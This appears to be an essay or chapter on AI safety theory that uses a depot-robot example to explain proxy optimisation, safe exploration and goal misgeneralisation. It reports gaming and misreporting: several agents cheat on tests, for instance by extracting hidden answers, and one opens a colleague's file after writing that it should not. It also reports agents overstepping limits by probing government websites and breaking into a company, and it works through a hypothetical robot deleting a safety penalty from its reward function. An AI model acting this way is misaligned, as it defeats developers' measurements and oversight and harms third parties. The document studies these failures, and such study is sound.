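| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Partly optimised | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A designer who stopped watching at the middle row would think the proxy was working well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles, every attribute left out of the score ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could still trade some of it for a higher score. In a crowded depot, the clear space in front of a fire exit is such an attribute, so a robot that earns points only for parcels will eventually use that space for storage.

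They also give two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a compact set.) This holds, for example, when each attribute matters less the more of it there is. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then, for any level of utility, a low enough floor on that attribute means the robot will end up below that level, whichever J attributes the designers chose.

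In practice, attributes can only get so bad. Once the depot robot has completely blocked the exit, it can't block it any further, and its battery limits what else it can do. The theorems are therefore more informative about the direction of the drift than about its size, which depends on what the designers left out. They also assume that the robot never stops optimising and that nobody revises the proxy. Without those assumptions, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show, there are two remedies. If the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its current level, each gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. If a person regularly rewrites the proxy to name the attributes that matter most at the time, a robot that wastes nothing and doesn't move too fast will keep making things better. The second remedy works only while the robot lets the person rewrite its objective.

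Putting too much into a proxy can be just as bad. Designers often add a small reward for an intermediate step towards the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for one simple environment, that such a reward can produce severe misalignment. In a depot version, the robot would earn 1 point for each pallet it delivers, and each delivery would keep it away from the loading bay for 100 time steps. To get it to the bay on time, the designers add 0.05 points for every time step it spends there. Delivering pallets then earns about 0.01 points per time step and standing in the bay earns 0.05, so a robot that maximises its average reward never delivers anything.

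Since nobody can list everything that matters, developers often train a reward model instead, a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Skalse and colleagues considered such learned rewards almost certainly hackable. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight openly available reward models on pairs of one good and one hacked response. On average, the models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. In the "hedge stripping" category, one model did so in only 21% of pairs. Size alone didn't help, as a model with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than several smaller ones.

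### Reward hacking in current models

Language-model agents now cheat on tests often enough to make the results unreliable. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task disallows, as cheating. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had run in the same harness (the program that connects a model to its tools). In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

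| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Under the usual rule, the model comes out roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Discarding the attempts leaves no data at all for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR calls none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but it based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

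*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) measures how often agents cheat. Each of its environments gives an agent a hard task, makes it clear from the context that the agent should do the work honestly, and plants a clue to a shortcut. For example, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken from what it shows, while the image's metadata point to a file containing the coordinates. The agent counts as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices the clue. Averaged over ten categories, cheating rates for nine current agents ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47%.

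The average cheating rates conceal large differences between tasks and between harnesses. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every knowledge-work task but in only 2% of the board games. Muse Spark 1.3's cheating rate was 41.6% in the harness made by Meta, its developer, and 96.6% in a general-purpose one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which used 21 games, likewise found that a model's tendency to hack in one setting doesn't predict what it will do in another. Phan and colleagues deliberately gave agents opportunities to cheat, so their percentages don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use. They also warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the particular opportunities it was given.

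Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also attempted some of the same tasks. They found fewer of the planted clues, as one would expect if stronger search uncovers more flaws. They also acted on a smaller share of the clues they found, which weaker search doesn't explain.

Thaman found much lower rates among 13 earlier models, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In a typical exploit, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain entries, but it found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it. Measures such as removing access to these files cut exploits by 88% without reducing honest success. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but had little of the reinforcement learning that R1-Zero went through, exploited flaws 0.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning is the most obvious explanation for the difference,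 although the rest of the two models' later training also differed.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, advises against pooling rates from studies this different, because each gives models different opportunities and counts different things as exploits. The general finding does recur in *SysAdmin*, for which Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested seven models for power-seeking and report that specification gaming was the more pronounced failure. Most of this gaming damaged only test results, but Phan and colleagues note that OpenAI identified reward gaming as a contributing factor when its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

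### Does understanding the intention solve the problem?

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a chief executive who tells a very capable AI system to maximise profits. Most people would balance that instruction against norms such as not killing or stealing. Hibbard argues that the system would respect these norms only if its instructions included them, and would otherwise break them whenever it could escape the legal consequences.

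Thorstad thinks this kind of argument is outdated because it assumes a system with a primitive grasp of morality and of what people mean. He cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2023) to argue that language models show considerable moral understanding and are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly stated goal. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, as in a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. GPT-4o answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

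Thorstad is right about misreadings. When someone states a goal in a sentence, a system that has learned how people use such sentences can fill in what the speaker left out. A depot robot with a language model could infer that the fire exit has to stay clear, even if nobody mentioned it.

An agent can understand what its programmer intended and still maximise something else. A training algorithm that reinforces whatever earned a high reward uses the number the reward function returned, not the programmer's intention. Similarly, a tax adviser may know what Parliament meant by a law and still use a loophole, because clients pay for lower tax bills. Better understanding can even make gaming easier, since an agent that knows where the objective differs from the intention also knows where to look for loopholes.

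This reply is strongest for agents that choose their actions by search or reinforcement learning against a coded score. Language models get much of their behaviour from imitating human text, and people asked for a cancer cure seldom respond by causing cancer. GPT-4o's answer may well reflect this. But developers now also train these models with a good deal of reinforcement learning, and Thaman's comparison of the two DeepSeek models suggests that this training matters.

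GPT-4o was also only describing what it would do. *CheatBench* records what newer models do when a task is hard to do honestly. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After a checking program had rejected seven attempts, the model tracked down a colleague's submission. It wrote that using the work would misrepresent its own abilities and that it shouldn't look at the file, but it opened the file with its next command. Misunderstanding can't explain that, although this is a single run and a model's written reasoning may not show what caused the action. Thaman's episodes are more ambiguous. In 72% of them the model gave an explicit rationale, which often treated the exploit as ordinary problem-solving, and it is hard to tell whether those models had misunderstood the purpose of the task.

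Other results give Thorstad some support. Phan and colleagues found that adding "Don't cheat!" or asking for the agent's own work could reduce cheating substantially, though neither reliably prevented it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work. That reminders helped at all suggests that what a model understands influences what it does. All nine agents presumably understood the tasks about equally well, so the gap between 11% and 78% probably comes from how their developers trained them and set them up. Reading a colleague's file is also far less harmful than giving people tumours, and none of these studies shows misspecification growing to the catastrophic scale that Thorstad's paper is about.

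A developer could have a language model judge whether each outcome is what people meant, and use its verdict as the reward. The agent would then gain from any outcome that fooled the judge, just as hacked responses fooled the reward models in *HARVE*. Such a judge would probably still be much better than counting barcode scans, since it could tell a delivery from a parcel going back and forth under the scanner. Its reliability would depend on how hard the agent searched for the judge's mistakes.

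## Exploration: acting in order to find out

The depot robot cannot learn what is behind the door in the far wall by searching its world model, because the model has no data about the other side. It has to open the door to find out. Exploration means taking an action for what it may teach and not only for its expected reward, while exploitation means using what the agent already knows to get as much reward as it can. Exploration takes time away from exploitation, since the robot delivers nothing in the step it spends opening the door.

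An article in The Conversation traces the problem of exploration to the pathologist William Thompson, who asked in 1933 how a doctor should assign two untested treatments to a succession of patients to cure as many as possible. A doctor who always gives the treatment that has worked better so far may permanently reject the one that is actually better after a few unlucky early results, but a doctor who keeps testing both will give some patients a treatment that already looks inferior. The doctor learns from these trials while the patients bear the risk, and an AI agent that explores can likewise put others at risk in order to learn.

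### Three ways to explore

The simplest method is to act at random now and then. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent usually takes the action with the highest score, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. Suppose the robot works beside the edge of a loading dock with ε set to 1%, and one of its ten actions would take it over the edge. It has a 0.1% chance of going over at each step and a 63% chance over 1,000 steps. A better world model wouldn't help, because the agent doesn't use the scores when it picks at random.

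An optimistic agent treats whatever it hasn't tried as excellent until it learns otherwise. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of R-MAX, an algorithm that adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to any action whose results it doesn't yet know well. The agent then either finds the action as good as hoped or learns that it isn't and moves on. An optimistic robot would keep away from the dock edge once it knew about the drop, but it would open the door at the first opportunity, because the bonus is the same whether the door leads to a hazard or a shortcut.

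A curiosity bonus rewards an agent for learning. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes agents that sometimes choose actions purely for how much they expect their beliefs to change, in whichever direction. If a robot thinks a door is equally likely to hide a cupboard or a staircase, opening it yields one bit of information. The bonus is the same if the robot thinks the door is equally likely to hide a cupboard or an open lift shaft, because opening it still yields one bit.

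An agent could also experiment on its own feedback. The article in The Conversation imagines a box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and an agent that reads the number through a camera and receives it as reward. So far the number on the box and the number in the camera have always matched, so the agent can't tell which one its reward depends on. It could find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The article argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would run this test if it risked little reward, given several assumptions about how the agent reasons. (The next section takes up what such an agent might do with the answer.)

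### The unopened door

A more careful robot would work out whether opening the door is worth the risk. Suppose it has n steps left and earns 1 point per step on its known route. Opening the door takes one step. There is a 1% chance that it reveals a route worth 5 points per step and a 0.1% chance that something behind it destroys the robot. Otherwise the robot goes back to its old route. Without discounting, opening the door is worth

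(n − 1) × (0.01 × 5 + 0.001 × 0 + 0.989 × 1) = 1.039 × (n − 1)

With 1,000 steps left, opening the door scores about 1,038 points and staying on the known route scores 1,000, so the robot opens the door. With 10 steps left, opening it scores about 9.4 and staying scores 10, so the robot leaves it shut. The two options break even at about 27 steps. Information is more valuable when the robot has more time to use it, and weaker discounting has a similar effect. With no end date, opening the door scores 9.4 against 10 when γ = 0.9, and 102.9 against 100 when γ = 0.99.

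With 1,000 steps left, the robot's choice to open the door is reasonable by its own measure. It would still open the door if the chance of destruction were as high as about 3.9%. But these probabilities are guesses. If the true chance were 5%, opening the door would be worth only 989 points, and a robot destroyed by opening it could not correct its estimate.

Now suppose that a neighbour's workshop lies behind the door, and that whatever destroys the robot would also wreck the workshop. If the damage were as bad as losing 100,000 parcels, the expected loss would be 100 points, more than twice the robot's expected gain of 38. The robot would still open the door, because its reward function counts only parcels. If 1,000 depots each ran the same robot and every robot opened a door like this one, the manufacturer should expect one accident. The designers could add a penalty for side effects,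 as a later section discusses, but they would have to anticipate the workshop or find a penalty that covers things they hadn't anticipated.

### Agents that must try everything

Much of the theory of exploration assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. The theorem about world models by Richens and colleagues also used this condition, which is called ergodicity. Ergodicity does not hold for a robot that can fall down a lift shaft and be unable to get out.

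Cohen and colleagues asked what happens without this assumption to agents that come with a very strong guarantee, "strong asymptotic optimality". Such an agent must eventually do as well as possible in every environment that a computer could simulate. Formally, with probability 1,

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

as the agent's history h grows longer. V^π(h) is the value of the agent's policy from that point on, and V*(h) is the best value that any policy could achieve from there. The words "from there" matter. A robot in the lift shaft satisfies the guarantee if nothing it could do down there would earn more.

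Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem's one assumption about the true environment is that no course of action leads to near-maximal rewards forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven".

The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the robot opens the door exactly 50 times and then never again, although it keeps passing it. Suppose also that a second depot is identical except that the 51st opening leads to the maximum reward forever. The robot's experience is the same in both depots, so it never opens the door a 51st time in the second depot either. It therefore falls short of the best possible value there forever, which the guarantee rules out. The same argument works for any computable plan of finite length, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

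If one of those plans has at least a probability ε of destroying the robot each time it is tried, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. With ε = 0.001, the robot has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and less than a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. It can avoid this only if, from some point on, it never meets a recognisable situation in which it could destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, but they argue that a capable agent in the real world could lose every means of destroying itself only by losing a great deal of its capacity.

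The theorem covers any event, not just the destruction in the title. For example, wrecking the neighbour's workshop must either happen eventually or become inaccessible to the agent.

The theorem describes agents very different from any robot on sale. It gives no timescale, and "eventually" could be much longer than a machine's working life. The agents known to have this guarantee, or a weaker one about average performance that leads to a similar result, are idealised designs that consider every computable environment. Researchers can run only approximations of them. Designers shouldn't want the guarantee. An agent that simply maximises its expected reward can decide that it has explored enough.

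In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of ½. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that it always gives 0. At the start, trying the second action once is worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.59 against 0.50 for the first. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another try is worth at most 0.46, so the agent gives up on it and may miss the larger reward.

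### Safer exploration and its costs

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If the agent cannot tell in advance which is which, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Safe exploration therefore needs information from a source other than the agent's own trial and error, and the proposed methods differ mainly in where they get it.

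Moldovan and Abbeel's robot follows a policy only if, were it recalled at a random moment, it could return home with a probability of at least δ, the safety level. The robot must also be able to identify the way back. If one of two passages leads home and the other is a trap, it has to be able to tell which is which. Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, although it rules out some safe exploration.

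The method was tested in a simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
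| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the other three learned more. Caution therefore doesn't always reduce how much an agent learns, although this result comes from one area of terrain and the rover began with a satellite map. The rule also protects only the robot's ability to return, so a robot could wreck the neighbour's workshop and still follow the rule if it could get back to its charger.

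Other methods start from a set of states known to be safe and expand it gradually. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) did this for a simulated rover with less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's method. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) adds a new state s to the set if a state s′ already in it satisfies

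l(s′) − L × (distance from s to s′) ≥ h

Here h is the required level of safety, l(s′) is a cautious estimate of the safety at s′, and L is the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance. Suppose the robot needs a floor that can bear 80 kg. It has established that the floor bears at least 100 kg where it stands, and the limit changes by at most 10 kg per metre. It may then move up to 2 metres. If the assumptions hold, the robot stays safe with high probability. But someone has to supply the initial safe set and the value of L, and 10 kg per metre would be far too low at the edge of a loading dock, where the floor's strength drops to zero within a centimetre.

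Another approach is to state the limit directly. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its reward subject to a cap on some expected cost. The designers could tell the robot to deliver as many parcels as possible with at most a 0.05% chance of damaging anything on either side of the door. The robot estimates that opening the door carries a 0.1% chance of damage, so it would not open it. This works only if the robot can estimate the chance of damage before it acts. Plaut and colleagues point out that some of this work assumes that the agent knows the exact constraint in advance, and other work assumes that the agent knows a fully safe policy and that someone resets it periodically.

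Newer methods try to respect the limits during learning as well as after it. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent keep several models of how its environment might work and enforce the constraints in all of them at once. They tested this in simulation and on real robots. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) has the agent explore by trying slightly altered policies. It proves that, over T updates, all of these policies keep a margin from every limit with a probability of at least 1 − Tδ, where δ is a chance of failure (unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's δ). If δ were one in a million, the chance of a breach over 1,000 updates would be at most 0.1%. Both guarantees depend on technical assumptions about the environment, and both methods enforce only the limits that someone has specified.

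The robot could also ask someone who knows the building. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose the action, which it does more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that its reliance on the mentor falls towards zero and that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee let the mentor choose about 7% of its steps and did better than both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. One advantage of having the mentor act, rather than approve the agent's plans, is that a person may never do certain dangerous things simply because they are complicated and unfamiliar, but might not recognise the danger if asked. Mentee can still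 enter a trap when it chooses its own actions, if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

Plaut and colleagues have their agent ask a mentor for help when its situation doesn't resemble any it has met before. They prove that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both go to zero, even if some mistakes are permanent and the agent never sees the same state twice. But the guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. In their bound, the total shortfall grows with the number of steps T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Cutting the guaranteed average shortfall to a tenth therefore takes 10,000 times as many steps if n = 1 and 10²² times as many if n = 10. Real agents may do much better than this worst case. The method also requires a competent mentor who is available to answer.

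A pessimistic agent assumes the worst about what it doesn't know. One version considers every world model that fits its experience reasonably well and judges each plan by the model in which it turns out worst. If even one plausible model predicts that the robot will be destroyed behind the door, the robot won't open it and so never finds the better route. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as high as the designers like, avoid causing events of a kind that has never happened before, and that it can still perform as well as a mentor. Nobody has to define which events are bad, so this guarantee could protect the neighbour's workshop even if nobody mentioned it. But the agent is practical to compute only for very simple classes of models, and the guarantee doesn't cover kinds of bad events that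 have happened before.

Finally, an agent can make its mistakes in a simulation, where a fall from the dock does no damage. But the simulator has to include the dock, and its programmers may know no more than the robot about what is behind the door. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will always meet situations that their training left out. Developers can let agents that use computers try things in a copy of a running system. *TClone* (2026), which describes a way to make such copies quickly, warns that each copy may still attempt external actions, such as sending messages or submitting forms. An agent that tries 20 approaches in parallel could send 20 real emails.

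### Language-model agents in unfamiliar systems

Language-model agents seldom explore by any of the formal methods above. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that they vary their behaviour by sampling differently from a fixed distribution, without improving a predictive model as they go, and that researchers shouldn't call this curiosity. But they do act to find things out. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) classes a step as exploratory if it usefully tests or rules out a plausible option without being part of the main route to success. A failed command counts if it reveals a missing tool and the agent adapts, but not if the agent repeats it without learning from the failure.

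*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how thoroughly such agents explore. The researchers put each agent in three kinds of simulated world (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) with no task and up to 100 steps, and counted the share of listed places, objects and other facts that it discovered. A second agent, always the small model Qwen3-4B, then attempted tasks using the first agent's notes.

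| Explorer | Share discovered | Change in the second agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks made Qwen3-4B explore less. When Ye and colleagues alternated it with training that rewarded discoveries, the model's success rate rose from 73.9% to 77.2%, and to 79.5% if it could explore before starting. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to train agents to explore. However, the exploration score counts only an agent's discoveries, with no penalty for damage it causes while exploring.

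Agents can find useful information and still fail to use it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments of three standard tests. In 97.5% of runs on one test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that would return the full solution, but it called the command in only 0.5% of runs. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs and used it in 37–50%. More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's rate of use on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%.

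Engländer and colleagues treat an agent's use of the planted solution as a sign of useful curiosity. *CheatBench*, described in the previous section, counts much the same behaviour as cheating, because its tasks make clear that the agent should do the work itself. An agent that doesn't use a solution file may have missed its importance or chosen not to use it, and a count of commands can't distinguish the two. Training an agent to follow up whatever it finds could make it better at both honest work and cheating, unless the training also teaches it which finds are off limits.

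An agent that explores real systems can affect their owners, who never agreed to be part of the experiment. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents used several US government websites in unexpected ways, mostly during routine research tasks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found further probing by AI agents, including two failed hacking attempts, but no case in their data of agents obtaining non-public information. A failed attempt takes an agent only a step or two, but the US Department of Education had to review its systems before it could report that one such attempt had done no damage.

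## Learning: what the agent comes to pursue

When the depot robot opens the door in the far wall, it learns about the building and may also change what it tries to do next. The designers write the reward function, but the robot compares plans using its value function, which is learned from experience during training. A robot can therefore come to pursue the wrong thing even if its reward function is exactly right.

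### How reward shapes a value function

In an earlier example, a jammed conveyor belt lowered one of the robot's estimates from 10 to 9.9. A table with a separate entry for each state could store that correction without changing any other estimate. A neural network computes all its estimates from the same weights, so correcting one also changes the estimates for states it represents similarly. This lets the robot estimate the value of a shelf it has never seen. But the rewards may not determine which similarities the network should use.

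Suppose the network scores putting a parcel on a shelf as

score = w₁ × delivery + w₂ × blue

The first input, "delivery", is 1 for a delivery shelf and 0 for any other. The second, "blue", is 2 for a blue shelf and 0 for any other, because colour fills much of the camera image and gives a stronger signal. In the training depot, every delivery shelf is blue, no other shelf is, and each delivery earns 1 point. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 predict the rewards perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight in proportion to its input. If both weights start at zero, they end at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4.

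The company then moves the robot to a depot with a red delivery shelf and a blue returns shelf. The delivery shelf scores 0.2 and the returns shelf 0.8, so the robot fills the returns shelf with parcels. More training in the first depot would not have helped, because the prediction error there had already reached zero.

The same thing can happen with long-term value. A value function is correct for a given reward function if, in every state,

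V(s) = max over actions a of the expected value of r + γV(s′)

Training checks this equation only in the states that the agent visits. Everywhere else, the network extrapolates.

### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment, where it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. A robot that skilfully pursues the wrong goal in a new depot, such as filling the returns shelf, could be more dangerous than one that has lost its capabilities and gets stuck at the first corner.

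Goal misgeneralisation also differs from specification gaming. The robot that scans one parcel all day earns a high reward because of a flaw in its reward function, which its designers can correct. The robot at the returns shelf earns nothing, and its reward function correctly counts deliveries, so the designers have no flaw in the function to correct.

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

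The researchers suggest that the agents had learned to move right rather than to reach the coin, but other goals, such as reaching the end wall, could also explain the behaviour. They therefore examined the agent's critic, which estimates values, separately from its actor, which chooses moves. The critic gave much higher values to the end of the level than to anywhere else, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned to value reaching the wall and the actor had learned to move right, although both had trained on the same rewards. A planner that scored its plans with this critic would presumably have stopped at the wall.

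In another experiment, an agent has to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then reversed the ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake and not just as a means to the reward, perhaps because it encountered keys more often than rewards.

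Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for whether a failing system is pursuing the wrong goal or has no goal. They compute two probabilities for a path τ that the system took. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability that an agent with a goal would take that path, averaged over many possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is the equivalent average for systems that follow fixed rules without any goal. If the reward is low and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average, the system has a misgeneralised goal. On a 20 × 20 grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, and about 0.07 for the path of a system that moved at random until it hit a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and its result depends on which goals the researchers consider.

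### Training that tells the goals apart

CoinRun's 100,000 levels differed in almost everything except the coin's position. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. The shelf example shows why a few cases can have such a large effect. If training continues until the error is zero, a single red delivery shelf in the training depot forces w₁ to be 1 and therefore w₂ to be 0.

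*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level. Varying the position worked less well in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

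Designers therefore need training cases in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these distinguishing levels. In its version of the key game, a level with 3 keys and 10 chests hardly distinguishes an agent that values keys from one that values chests, since both open chests. A level with 10 keys and 3 chests does, because the agent that values keys makes long detours. Minimax regret training minimises the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible policy. A key collector falls furthest short in distinguishing levels, so this training gives them weight even if they are rare. But the designers' range of possible levels has to include them.

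*CoinRun* (2023) tries to resolve the ambiguity after training. Its agent, ACE, trained with the coin on the right and then kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward information from those levels. The paper reports that ACE generalised to the intended goal. This is encouraging for a game with one prominent ambiguity, but in a depot many things happen to occur together.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal that are simpler or occur more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. An agent with limited experience or computing power may even earn more of the true reward if its training rewards it for something easier to pursue. A developer who looks only at performance would then have a reason to keep the substitute.

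### Goals in language models

Language models are a more complicated case because reward is only part of what shapes them. Michael Cohen, in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, describes ChatGPT as a system that continues text plausibly while also trying to increase a reward its developers supplied in training. Much of its behaviour therefore comes from imitating people, who have goals of their own.

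Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes the tests. As long as the tests are sound, the goals "write a working program" and "make the tests pass" fit the training history equally well. If the agent later edits a test to make it pass, an observer can't tell from the edit alone whether the agent learned specification gaming or misgeneralised. It learned specification gaming if similar edits earned reward in training, and it misgeneralised if they never did and this edit would earn nothing under the training reward either. The cheating that Phan and colleagues measured is ambiguous in the same way, because outsiders seldom know what a commercial model's training rewarded.

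Developers also can't vary a language model's training as neatly as they can vary a coin's position. They would need tasks in which a program can pass the tests without working, and a grader that can detect such programs. A grader that missed some of them would reward the wrong goal in the cases meant to rule it out.

### An agent that keeps learning in use

The CoinRun agent had finished learning before its test. In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), Steven Byrnes considers a more capable kind of agent, whose world model, value function and planner all keep learning while it is in use. Byrnes argues that such an agent could hardly do without this continued learning. If it picks up a new idea in a conversation, it has to give the idea a score before it can learn when to use it. If it is trying to invent a better microscope and realises that it needs a smaller laser, it has to start valuing a smaller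 laser.

The value function in this design scores concepts in the agent's world model, while the reward function takes whatever input its programmers chose, such as the state of a button. A person without the concept of football can't want to play it, even if they would enjoy it. Conversely, someone can dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, although no sense organ reports on it. Byrnes lists several ways in which the two functions can drift apart:

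- The history of rewards may be ambiguous. A penalty for lying and a penalty for being caught lying look the same to an agent whose every lie was caught.
- The agent may credit the wrong cause, as the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett did when she took butterflies in her stomach on a date for love. She was coming down with flu.
- The world model may change. An agent that aims to do what its programmer wants may discover that the programmer wants contradictory things, and nothing in its training settles what it should do then.

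A commenter on the post objected that a value function estimates future rewards, so it isn't supposed to equal the reward function. Byrnes accepted the correction, but his argument still holds because each item on the list can also make the agent's estimate of future rewards wrong.

Byrnes has also pointed out that, in most designs of this kind, a component of the reward function that has never been triggered has no influence on what the agent currently pursues. Suppose the depot robot's reward function includes a large penalty for blocking the fire exit during an alarm, but there has never been an alarm. The penalty has therefore not affected the robot's value function. If the robot can model its own learning process well enough, it can still predict that the first penalty would change its behaviour and so reduce its deliveries.

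With γ = 0.99, a robot that earns one point per step by delivering parcels expects 100 points. Suppose that the penalty, once triggered, would halve the robot's later deliveries, and that the robot can delete the penalty from its reward function in one step. Deleting it leaves the robot with 99 points by its present scores. If the robot keeps the penalty and an alarm comes soon, it loses 50 points. It therefore deletes the penalty if the chance of such an alarm is above 2%, and nothing corrects it when an alarm does come.

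This is reward tampering: changing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task. The agent must be able to predict how it will learn and to edit its reward function, and an ordinary depot robot can do neither. Byrnes thinks people already do something similar when they put their phone across the room so it won't distract them later. For the fire exit, the designers could trigger the penalty in simulated alarms during training, but they can simulate only events they have thought of.

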